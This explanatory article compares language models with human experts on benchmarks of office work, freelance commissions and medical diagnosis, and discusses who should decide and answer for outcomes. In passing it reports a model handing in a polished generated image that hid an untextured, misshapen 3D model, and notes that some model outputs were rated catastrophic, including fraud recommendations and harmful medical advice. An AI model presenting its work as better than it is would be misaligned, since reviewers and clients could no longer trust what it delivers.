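# Language models and human experts on well-specified tasks, and who should answer for the decisions

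## Specified tasks, predictions and responsibility for decisions

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and produces text in reply to requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Current versions can also read images and files, search the web, run code and operate other software. On a growing number of tasks, their answers match or surpass those of trained people. For example, models have outscored doctors at diagnosing patients from written cases. Even when a model is more accurate, it remains an open question who should make the final decision and who should answer for it if it turns out wrong.

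Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from well-specified tasks. A task is well specified when somebody has fixed its inputs, goal and standard of success before the work starts, so that a grader can mark the answer. "Translate this contract into German using the firm's glossary" nearly meets this definition. "Sort out our problems in Germany" is poorly specified, because whoever takes it on must first find out what the problems are and which of them matter. How well a task is specified is separate from how difficult it is. Proving a famous conjecture, for example, is about as well specified as a task can be, but it can take a century.

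### Two tests of professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from ordinary office work. The test covers 44 occupations in which people work mostly on a computer, drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. OpenAI hired practitioners, with 14 years of experience on average, to turn pieces of their own work into tasks. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and the deliverable that the expert produced, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published scores are based on 220 of them. An expert needs about seven hours to complete one.

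Other experts from the same occupation read the request and rank two or more unlabelled deliverables, which takes over an hour per comparison. The blinding is slightly imperfect because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally included its own name in its work. Any two experts reached the same verdict only 71% of the time. The experts rated 89% of the tasks as well specified.

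When the test came out, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Graders judged its work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. By April 2026 the figure was 84.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to OpenAI's table in The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.5, claims a "new class of intelligence"* (2026). OpenAI was reporting on its own product with its own test. Counting ties also raises the score somewhat, since a model exactly as good as the experts would score above 50%. But the rise is far too large for either point to explain.

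*Remote Labor Index* (2025) tests models on whole commissions. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, of the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, bought samples of past work from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and added a few projects from elsewhere. After screening, they had 240 projects, including architectural plans, product designs, animated advertisements, computer games and data analyses. Each project includes a client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The professionals took 28.9 hours on average (median 11.5), and the average price was $633. Graders compare the model's version with the professional's, knowing which is which, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

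At the launch in October 2025, the best agent (a model that can carry out a series of actions with software tools) passed on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Some of that rise may come from a more generous set-up. The newer models worked on a desktop with more than 30 professional applications for up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised each draft.

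GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on one test and 6.3% on the other, although both consist of well-specified tasks. Specifying a task clearly makes it possible to grade the work but doesn't make a model good at it.

The kind of work looks like a better explanation for the gap than the length of the tasks, because so many of the freelance projects involve 3D models, video or technical drawing. The models did worse on GDPval tasks that take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the freelance projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* sorted the failures of the early agents and found that 45.6% of the failed projects were of amateur quality and 35.7% were incomplete, with some projects counted under both. The successes clustered in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

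Someone approving a model's work may need to open the files to check it. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture should have shown was untextured and misshapen, which a grader could discover only by opening the file in the right program. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge from a frontier model and tuned it to agree with human graders on older systems. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human graders passed.

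Neither test covers the parts of a job that are hard to write down in advance. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on talking to colleagues or on a lot of tacit knowledge, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require dealing with the client. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness. But they do not think high scores would mean the automation of whole professions, because the tasks are too self-contained.

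Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints about where in the files to find the data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5, a 2025 model, did worse with the shorter prompts, mostly because it failed to work out the missing context. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch page from September 2026, that its newest model fills in routine gaps and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. That may well be true, but the page's tables contain no GDPval score for either full or shortened prompts.

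Executive decisions are even messier. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier models on 413 business problems that specialists had drawn from their own cases. The best model solved 56.9% of them, while the specialists' own answers reached 92.4% on a subset of 33. The true gap is probably smaller, because the specialists had rewritten each question until a weaker model failed it, and those who wrote the 33 answers had also written the checklists for marking them.

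### What it means to match an expert

"The model matches the experts" can describe quite different results, depending on which experts are compared and what tools they use. Suppose that a group of accountants all check the same hundred tax returns, each of which contains one error. The average accountant finds 70 of the errors and the best finds 88. A model that finds 80 does better than the average accountant but worse than the best. If the accountants used the checking software they have at work and their average rose to 83, the same model would do worse than the average accountant too.

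The human baseline is the people a model is compared with, together with the time, tools and information they had. GDPval's baseline is one piece of work by one expert, produced in the course of a real job. OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten, so these experts are probably better than the average practitioner, but one person's work doesn't represent the best the profession can do. The Remote Labor Index sets a tougher bar than it may seem to, because the researchers kept only projects that a professional had completed properly. Its baseline therefore leaves out the cases where freelancers fail to follow the brief or hand in poor work, and a client choosing between a freelancer and a model would want to know how often that happens.

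For a practical decision, the right baseline for a model is whoever would otherwise do the work. That might be a specialist with a colleague to consult in a well-staffed hospital, or nobody in a village without a doctor.

A win rate also counts all losses equally. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to rate how bad GPT-5's work was on tasks where it had lost to the human. The most common verdict was that the work was usable but weaker than the expert's. In 23% of the ratings, the new grader thought the model's version was better. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were catastrophic, a category that covers failures such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. Two models with the same win rate could have very different rates of catastrophic failure. Whether that difference matters depends on how much harm such failures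 do, which a test of accuracy doesn't measure.

### Prediction and judgment

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) divide a decision into prediction and judgment. A prediction is an estimate of an unknown fact, such as the probability that a patient has a disease. They use "judgment" narrowly, to mean weighing how good or bad each possible outcome would be.

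The decision maker chooses an action x without being able to observe the state of the world, θ, and receives a payoff u(x, θ). A prediction gives her information about θ, while judgment is the work of finding out u. Textbook decision theory assumes she already knows u, but the economists assume that finding it out takes time and effort.

The first example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. The bank would refuse a payment it knew was fraudulent and approve one it knew was honest. When it is unsure, it also has to know how bad it would be to turn away an honest customer or to pay a thief. The second example is a scan that appears to show a mass in the liver, with a 66.6% chance that the mass is benign, a 33.3% chance that it is malignant and a 0.1% chance that it is not there at all. A machine could produce those percentages, but somebody still has to work out the value of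 doing a biopsy, and of doing nothing, in each of the three situations.

A small model in the same chapter gives the extreme case. There is a safe action that pays S in every state and a risky action that pays either more than that (R) or less (r). Before she has exercised any judgment, all that the decision maker knows about the risky action is that in any given state it pays R with probability v. Assume that this makes the safe action look at least as good:

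vR + (1 − v)r ≤ S

Suppose she now has a machine that identifies the state perfectly. She still doesn't know what the risky action would yield in that state, so her calculation is unchanged and she takes the safe action. The prediction has no value to her until she can also exercise judgment, because she then has to think through only the state she is in. In a version with many states, better judgment becomes more valuable with each additional state the machine can identify.

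The model assumes that only people can supply judgment. That assumption was reasonable for the prediction software of 2019 but is shakier for language models. Anybody can ask a language model what to do, and a recommendation to operate or to refuse a loan includes some weighting of the outcomes, whether or not it is stated. A language model might even guess quite well what a particular patient would prefer. But that guess is itself a prediction, and it does not settle whose preferences should count when the patient, the hospital and the insurer want different things.

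For a yes-or-no decision, prediction and judgment fit together in a few lines of algebra. Take a doctor who is considering a drug for a possible infection. Let p be the probability that the patient has the infection, B the gain from treating a patient who has it, and C the cost of treating a patient who does not, both measured against doing nothing. The expected benefit of treating is

pB − (1 − p)C

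and treatment is worthwhile when this is above zero. That means pB > (1 − p)C, or p(B + C) > C, or

p > C / (B + C)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, p*. With B = 20 and C = 1, it is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The doctor should therefore treat a patient with only a 5% chance of infection, because leaving an infected patient untreated is much worse than giving an uninfected patient an unnecessary drug.

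Other costs give other answers from the same prediction:

| Gain if present (B) | Cost if absent (C) | Threshold p* | Choice when p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 4.8% | treat |
| 20 | 5 | 20% | do not treat |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | do not treat |
| 1 | 20 | 95.2% | do not treat |

The second row could describe the same infection treated with a drug that has worse side effects. The last could describe an operation that would badly harm a healthy person and help a sick one only a little. The formula depends only on the ratio of B to C, so using it doesn't require putting a price on health, but someone does have to decide how many needless treatments are as bad as one missed infection.

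If a better model corrected the 10% to 12%, a doctor who puts C at 1 would still treat, and a doctor who puts it at 5 still would not. A much better model would reduce the disagreement, because it would move most patients' probabilities close to 0% or 100%, where all four rows of the table lead to the same choice. For the patients who stay in the middle, making the 12% more precise would not show whether C is 1 or 5.

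The formula's one strict requirement is that the model be calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. If the model gives a group of patients a 3% chance of infection but 8% of them are infected, a doctor with a threshold of 4.8% will wrongly send the whole group home. A model can be very good at ranking patients from most to least likely to be ill and still be poorly calibrated.

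### Who decides, who explains and who pays

One person may weigh the outcomes, another may make the choice, and a third may have to pay if it goes wrong. Decision authority is the right to make the final choice. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and accept its consequences, including blame. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm the decision caused.

For example, a weather app might give a 30% chance of thunderstorms on the day of a school trip to the mountains. The teacher leading the trip has the authority to call it off. If she goes ahead and the children get caught in a storm, the head teacher has to explain to the parents why the school let teachers decide that morning. The teacher will also have to explain her decision, since several people can be accountable for the same one. If a child is hurt and a court finds that the school was careless, the school or its insurer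 will typically pay, and the teacher may owe nothing. The app supplied the prediction, but it doesn't have to explain the decision or pay compensation.

Suppose the school, tired of arguments, adopts a rule that whenever the app shows more than 20%, an automatic message cancels the trip. The teacher no longer makes the final choice. But the app cannot face the parents or pay damages, so people or organisations must still be accountable and liable. Whoever chose the 20% threshold did the judging, in the last section's sense, once for every future trip, perhaps without thinking of it as judging.

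The same example shows the main ways to divide a decision between a person and a model. The teacher may look at the sky and decide alone. The app may decide alone, as under the 20% rule. The teacher may read the forecast and then decide, as a person advised by a model. Or the app may cancel the trip while the teacher has the power to reverse it, so that a person checks the model. Replacing the model's answer with one's own is called an override. The last two arrangements have different results on a busy morning when the teacher never looks at her phone. The app's answer stands if her role is to check it, but if the app only advises her, there is no decision until she makes one.

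The remaining option is to divide the cases. The app could cancel every trip above 60%, let every trip below 5% go ahead, and leave the rest to the teacher.

In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) reviewed 113 papers on decisions people make with help from language models. They found 17 recurring arrangements, even though they excluded systems designed to run without a person. They list control over the decision as one of the choices a designer has to make. When they tried different arrangements on real clinical cases, the arrangement could change the model's answer. A model's accuracy in one arrangement may therefore not hold in another.

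People who work with a model often do worse than the model alone, so having a person check the model is not always the safest of these options. Checking also takes a lot of time. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a GDPval task themselves and 109 minutes to assess somebody else's attempt. GPT-5 produced its version about 90 times faster than a person. But once an expert had reviewed each attempt and redone the ones that fell short, which was most of them, the whole process was only 1.12 times as fast as having the expert do everything. Better models will raise that figure, but on these averages it cannot go much above 3.6 as long as a person spends 109 minutes on each review, even if the model never makes a mistake.

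That creates pressure to skip the review, and the threshold formula gives a rough idea of when skipping it would be reckless. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, and roughly 3% of those losses were catastrophic, so a little under 2% of tasks ended in catastrophe. A review costs $86 in wages. If it always caught the catastrophe and nothing else were at stake, it would pay for itself whenever a catastrophe costs more than about $4,700. A muddled internal slide deck will rarely do that much damage, but a wrong diagnosis easily can. The same model, with the same error rate, could reasonably work unchecked on slide decks and under close supervision on diagnoses.

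## Diagnosis from written cases and patient records

A diagnosis is a prediction about which disease a patient has, and researchers can grade it if the correct answer eventually becomes known. In 1959 Ledley and Lusted argued in *Science* that difficult written cases were the right test for diagnostic computers, and researchers have used them ever since. Their favourite source is the clinicopathological conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which a doctor reasons through a puzzling patient's history before hearing the correct diagnosis. A vignette is a written case prepared for a test, with the relevant facts selected in advance. The answer being graded is usually a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the diseases that could explain the symptoms.

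Two 2026 studies in *Science* went beyond this format. The April study added the records of real emergency patients. The October study gave the model and the doctors very little information at first, and they had to find out the rest.

### Six experiments with o1

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested o1, an OpenAI model from late 2024 that works through a problem in writing before it answers. They used a preview version for five experiments with written cases and the finished model for the emergency patients. OpenAI has replaced o1 several times since, so current models would probably score higher.

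The first experiment used 143 of the journal's conference cases. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of them and ranked it first in 52%. Because the journal had published the cases, the model's training data might have included some of the answers. It listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of cases from before its training data ended and 73.5% of later ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers also asked the model which test it would order next. It chose the right test in 87.5% of 136 cases, judging by what the patient's doctors had done, and one that would have been unhelpful in 1.5%.

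The other vignettes came from earlier studies that had given them to doctors. Five dealt with management, or deciding what to do next for the patient, and 25 experts had helped write and mark them. The model's median score on these five was 89%, compared with 42% for GPT-4, a model from 2023, and 34% for doctors who could use search engines and medical reference works.

That is the largest gap in the study, but the graders took the doctors' scores from the earlier study and marked only the model's answers, so they knew they were marking a model. Marking against a list of points also favors thorough answers, which take a doctor much longer to write than a model. But GPT-4 writes long answers too, and it did only slightly better than the doctors, so thoroughness can't account for most of the gap.

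On six diagnostic vignettes, the model scored 97% and doctors with the usual resources scored 74%. The estimated lead was 20 points, but it is uncertain because there were so few cases, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 41. The older GPT-4 had already reached 92%.

In another experiment, graders used a ten-point scale to score written reasoning at four stages of 20 teaching cases. The model got full marks 78 times out of 80, compared with 28 out of 80 for attending doctors, who have finished their specialist training. Good written reasoning helps a colleague check a diagnosis, but the diagnosis can still be wrong.

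The last set of vignettes asked for probabilities, which the threshold formula in the previous section needs. A national sample of 553 doctors and other practitioners had estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test result in five primary care cases. Brodeur and colleagues gave the model the same questions and compared both sets of estimates with reference values from the medical literature. The model was far closer to the reference values than the practitioners on one case, about heart disease, and slightly better than GPT-4 overall. The practitioners' estimates were much more scattered than the model's. Some of this difference is expected, because a hundred answers from one model are more like a hundred answers from one doctor than answers from a hundred doctors. But the scatter would matter to patients, because two doctors with the same threshold will treat the same patient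 differently if one puts the risk at 3% and the other at 30%.

### Emergency patients at three points of care

The sixth experiment used cases from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), describes the procedure in more detail. The researchers randomly selected 80 patients from a two-week period, all of whom the hospital later admitted to a general ward or to intensive care. The published analysis covers 76 of them.

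The researchers copied the text in each patient's record at three moments. The first was triage, when a nurse decides how urgently a patient needs to see a doctor. The record then held little more than age, sex, the main complaint, vital signs, a short note and the nurse's guess at the problem. The second was after the emergency doctor's assessment, when the record included laboratory results and written reports of any scans. The third was admission, when it included the ward doctors' notes. For each moment, o1 and two attending doctors read the same text and named up to five possible diagnoses.

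Two other attending doctors had read each patient's entire record, including later visits, and agreed on the true diagnosis. They then graded the lists without knowing who had written them. To hide differences in style, the researchers used software to reduce every answer to a plain list of disease names, with abbreviations written out. When asked to guess whether a person or a model had written a list, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

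An answer counted as a success if the list included the exact diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Point of care | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 succeeded with 51 patients and the two doctors with 42 and 38. By admission, its lead over the first doctor had shrunk to two patients. Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences at the first two points but not at the third. The graders gave the same score only 54% of the time before they discussed their disagreements. Since they couldn't tell whether a list came from o1 or a doctor, their disagreements should have made the results noisier without favouring either side.

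This is better evidence than the vignettes provide, because nobody had edited the records for a test and the same graders scored both the model and the doctors. But two doctors are a small baseline. After the emergency doctor's assessment, their scores differed by nine points, nearly as much as o1's score differed from the better doctor's. Both specialized in internal medicine, and an emergency doctor, who sees patients with this little information every day, might have done better at triage.

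The records also contain doctors' reasoning. By the second point of care, o1 was reading the emergency doctor's account of the case, and by the third it had the ward doctors' assessment and plan. So its 81.6% at admission measures how well it can give a second opinion on work that doctors have already done. The patients' own doctors had made every decision before o1 saw the records. In an emergency department, many of those decisions are about who needs attention first, whom to admit and what to do immediately, and getting the diagnosis right is only part of making them well. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and ask for trials with patients under treatment.

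### Asking questions and ordering tests

Whoever writes a vignette has already decided which facts matter, which is part of a diagnostician's work. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft tried to restore that part of the task by turning 304 of the journal's conference cases into an interactive exercise. The player, a doctor or a model, starts with two or three sentences that give details such as the patient's age, main symptom and first treatment. The player can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

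A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the whole case file and releases a finding only when the player asks for it specifically. Players often asked for information that the published case didn't include. At first the gatekeeper replied that the result was unavailable, but players could infer from this that the question was off track. The researchers therefore had it invent a plausible result that fitted the rest of the case. This could have leaked the diagnosis, which the gatekeeper had access to. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as possibly problematic and concluded that none gave the diagnosis away.

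A third model compares the final answer with the published diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of four or five counts as correct, meaning that any error would not change the patient's treatment much. Automatic grading went badly wrong on the freelance projects in the last section, but here doctors checked 112 of the grades and disagreed with five. In four of those five, the model's grade was too strict.

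Players also run up a bill for visits and tests in each case. A visit costs $300 and covers any number of questions until the player orders a test. Software matches each test to a standard American billing code and looks up its price in one large US health system's 2023 price list. The bill leaves out travel, waiting and the risks of invasive tests, but it stops a player from winning by ordering every test.

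Microsoft's own player is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO. It is a set of instructions that makes one language model act as a panel of five doctors:

- "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a list of the three likeliest diseases and revises their probabilities after each finding.
- "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks up to three tests that would best separate those diseases.
- "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the favourite and suggests tests that could rule it out.
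- "Dr. Stewardship" proposes cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little.
- "Dr. Checklist" makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a structured debate, the panel chooses one action, then repeats the process. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other things, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

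The 2025 results were as follows:

| Player | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 as a panel, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several o3 panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors attempted only the 56 most recent cases. The models tended to do better on those cases than on the full set, so the choice of cases doesn't explain the doctors' low score.

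Somebody has to choose between the budget version of the panel and the combined panels, and that choice is a judgment in the economists' sense. The combined panels make 5.6 more correct diagnoses per hundred patients and cost an extra $4,788 per patient, or about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. Most people would find that cheap for a treatable cancer, but they might not for a disease with no treatment.

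### How fair the comparison with doctors is

The doctors' backgrounds and the test conditions may help explain why they scored only 20% despite a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen of the 21 worked in primary care and the other four were hospital generalists. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or any other outside source, because the published cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. Doctors routinely look things up, however, so they were tested without part of how they normally work.

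The version that *Science* published in October 2026 removed this restriction and let the generalists use textbooks and the internet (Lapid, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*). The generalists solved 36.1% of the 304 hard cases, and MAI-DxO solved 83.2% (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*). On a new set of 325 emergency cases, the doctors solved 46.8% and MAI-DxO solved 80.3%.

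The doctors' score on hard cases nearly doubled, so the objection had some force, although the two studies differ too much to attribute the whole rise to reference works. But a gap of 47 points remains, and lack of access to information can't explain it. If any of the doctors found a published case online, the true gap is even larger.

The new baseline is still a generalist working alone. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that patients like these usually end up with specialists or a whole team, whom the study left out. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient and isn't expected to name the subtype. The hospital teams behind the conference cases must have eventually solved nearly all of them, since the journal printed the answers. They may have needed weeks and many more tests, and the journal has little reason to print unsolved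 cases. Even so, 36% is a poor estimate of how often such patients get the right diagnosis. Nori and colleagues ask whether the proper comparison is with one doctor or with a hospital-like team.

The result is most relevant where the alternative really is a generalist working alone. A family doctor could use the system to work out which specialist a puzzling patient should see. Nori and colleagues also mention remote and poorly equipped clinics, but the case for using it there is weaker. MAI-DxO gets its accuracy partly by ordering scans, biopsies and specialised blood tests, and a clinic that cannot perform them would benefit less.

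The newer results also change the estimate of how much the panel contributes. UA.News reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 78.9% of the hard cases with a short, plain prompt, at about $8,400 per case. The panel added about four percentage points and saved about $3,000 per case. It helped GPT-5.5 more, raising its score from 72% to almost 87%, according to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*. On the emergency cases, however, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the panel, at similar cost. A hospital could therefore get most of the accuracy from a model without the panel.

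Microsoft also says that the tests its system ordered cost only a third to a half as much as the doctors' tests. That is hard to reconcile with the roughly $5,400 per case for GPT-5 with the panel, unless the doctors spent more than $10,000 per case. In 2025 they spent $2,963. Microsoft may have used a less expensive version of the panel for the cost comparison, or the doctors may have ordered far more tests once they could look things up.

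The emergency cases come from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital where Brodeur and colleagues also found their patients. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians reviewed the reference diagnoses in 71 of these records and corrected 13. If the unreviewed records have a similar error rate, nearly a fifth of their reference diagnoses are wrong. Such errors would lower the scores of both doctors and models and make small differences between models on this set hard to interpret.

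Other trials show how much the doctors' score depends on the set-up. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, summarises several of them. McDuff and colleagues (2025) showed 20 internists conference cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* as complete vignettes and let them name ten diseases. Ferber and colleagues (2026) put models inside a simulated hospital record system, also with cases from MIMIC-IV, and compared them with ten doctors on 311 cases. The study's cases covered only eight diseases.

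Tu and colleagues (2025) tested Google's system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) using actors who played patients in 159 scenarios, as in medical schools' practical examinations. The actors consulted either AMIE or a primary care doctor by text chat, without knowing which.

| Study | Task | Doctors | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nori and colleagues | Investigate hard cases, no references | 20% | 80% to 86% |
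| Microsoft in *Science* | Investigate hard cases, with references | 36% | 83% |
| McDuff and colleagues | Read complete hard cases, name ten diseases | 44% | 59% |
| Microsoft in *Science* | Investigate emergency cases, with references | 47% | 80% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Read triage notes, name five diseases | 50% and 55% | 67% |
| Tu and colleagues | Question an actor by chat, name one disease | 66% | 78% |
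| Ferber and colleagues | Investigate emergency cases covering eight diseases | 78% | 88% |

The doctors' scores range from 20% to 78%, mostly because of which cases the researchers chose and how much help they gave, so the scores are a poor guide to how often doctors are right in practice. The model scored higher than the doctors in every row, and this result is harder to dismiss because the rows cover different companies, models and kinds of case. But the trials share some weaknesses. Meeting patients by text chat is much less natural for a doctor than for a language model, and most of the human comparison groups were generalists.

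Two later studies used actors to test other parts of a consultation. Saab and colleagues (2026) let the actors send skin photographs, heart tracings and documents. A Google model included the right disease in its top three diagnoses in 80% of consultations, compared with 68% for the doctors. Liévin and colleagues (2026) followed imaginary patients over several visits, with clinical guidelines available. Graders judged the treatment plan from the first visit appropriate in 95% of the model's cases and 72% of the doctors'.

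### Dangerous misses and harmful advice

Like GDPval's win rate, a diagnostic score counts a missed heart attack the same as a missed muscle strain. In the teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues looked separately at the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. At the triage stage, o1-preview's list contained a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly better than GPT-4, the attending doctors or the trainees. With only 18 cases, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real advantage. The model had a large lead in explaining its reasoning, but the experiment did not show that it was better at avoiding the most harmful errors.

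Another weakness is how models respond to new information. Script concordance tests, which medical schools use, measure this one step at a time. Suppose a woman has chest pain and her doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung. Test-takers then learn that she took a long flight the day before, and choose whether this makes a clot much less likely, less likely, more likely or much more likely, or doesn't change the likelihood. A panel of experts answers the same question. Under the usual scoring, the panel's most popular answer earns a full mark and less popular ones earn a fraction. If twelve experts choose "more likely" and six choose "much more likely", the second answer earns half a mark.

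McCoy and colleagues (2025) built SCT-Bench from 750 such questions in ten international collections. According to the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a model with near-perfect marks on multiple-choice questions about medical knowledge may still do poorly on SCT-Bench. This is compatible with MAI-DxO's success, even though its panel has to revise its opinion after every finding. A model that overreacts to one clue can still reach the right diagnosis if it then orders a biopsy that settles the question, but in an emergency there may be no time for the biopsy. The test is also limited because it rewards agreement with experts, who can all make the same mistake.

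NOHARM, a test by Wu and colleagues (2025), checks models for dangerous advice on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for help. Experts rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. A model can lose marks for recommending something harmful or for leaving out something the patient needs. The worst of the 31 models tested gave responses with the potential for severe harm in 22.2% of cases.

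Scores on NOHARM were only moderately correlated with scores on existing tests of AI and medical knowledge. So a hospital that picked the model with the best knowledge scores might not get the safest one.

### What written cases leave out

Brodeur and colleagues note that both the doctors and the model in their study worked only from text. At a bedside, a doctor can hear how distressed a patient is, look at the scan itself and press on the abdomen. A written record includes such observations only if somebody made them and chose to record them, as a nurse or doctor had already done in the emergency records. A model working alone would need another way to get the same information, or a person to supply it.

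The choice of patients matters as much. Microsoft's hard cases included no healthy people or people with trivial complaints, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often their system would diagnose a disease in someone who didn't have it. The emergency patients in both *Science* studies had all been ill enough to need admission.

Suppose, for example, that a model detects 80% of the patients who have a certain rare disease and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't. In a collection of hard cases where half the patients have the disease, 94% of those it flags have it. In a family practice where one patient in a thousand has the disease, fewer than 2% do. The model's error rates are the same in both places, but in the family practice nearly every flag leads to worry and further tests for someone who doesn't have the disease. MAI-DxO was partly designed to avoid needless tests, which should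 help, but results from 304 cases of serious illness can't show whether it would order no tests for a patient who needs none.

Microsoft's next study will involve real patients, again at Beth Israel Deaconess. Lapid reports that it will test how well the system triages people in the emergency department's waiting room. According to UA.News, patients who consent will use the system alongside their standard treatment, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. This should show how well the system works for people who describe their symptoms badly or turn out to have nothing seriously wrong. Because the doctors will still control treatment, researchers will find it harder to learn whether following the system's advice would have left the patients better off.

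## Doctors who can consult or overrule a model

A doctor who uses a model at work usually sees its answer, compares it with her own and makes the final decision. Augmentation means that a person with a model does better than the person alone. Synergy means that the pair also does better than the model alone, which might not happen. In a hospital that gets augmentation without synergy, doctors do better than before, but patients would have received more accurate answers from the model alone.

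### Trials with written cases

The best-known trial dates from late 2023 and tested GPT-4, which is now several generations old. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American doctors to work with or without the model. Both groups could use search engines and medical reference works. Each doctor had an hour for up to six vignettes, which were based on real patients and had never been made public. For each vignette, the doctor named three possible diagnoses, listed the evidence for and against them, chose the most likely and proposed up to three next steps. The graders did not know who had used the model.

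The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 percentage points, so access to the model might have raised scores moderately or lowered them slightly. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

All 22 surviving transcripts show that the doctors used the model. But nine of the 25 doctors in that group had used such a program once at most, and they got no training, while the researchers had refined the prompt for the model's solo attempt over several rounds. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists this as one possible explanation. The doctors may also have stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trial did not test any of these explanations.

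A second trial dealt with management decisions, which often have no single right answer. If a scan happens to reveal a two-centimetre lump in the lung, an immediate biopsy may suit a patient who is unlikely to come back, while repeated scans may suit one with a short life expectancy. Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 doctors five case descriptions, revealing the details in stages. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, doctors without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%.

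This time the model clearly raised the doctors' scores, though some of the gain may not reflect better medicine. Doctors with the model wrote longer answers, which tended to earn more marks, and adjusting for length cut their lead from 6.5 points to 3.7. They also took about two minutes longer per case. Markers gave credit for good ideas but did not deduct marks for bad ones. When the researchers rated harm separately, they found little difference between the groups. Of the answers written with the model, 4.2% carried a high likelihood of harm, compared with 2.9% of the others. For a medium likelihood, the figures were 8.5% and 11.4%, respectively.

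McDuff and colleagues also tested their 20 internists with help from Google's model. According to the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, this help raised the doctors' score on the hard cases from 44.4% to 51.7%, still below the 59.1% the model scored alone.

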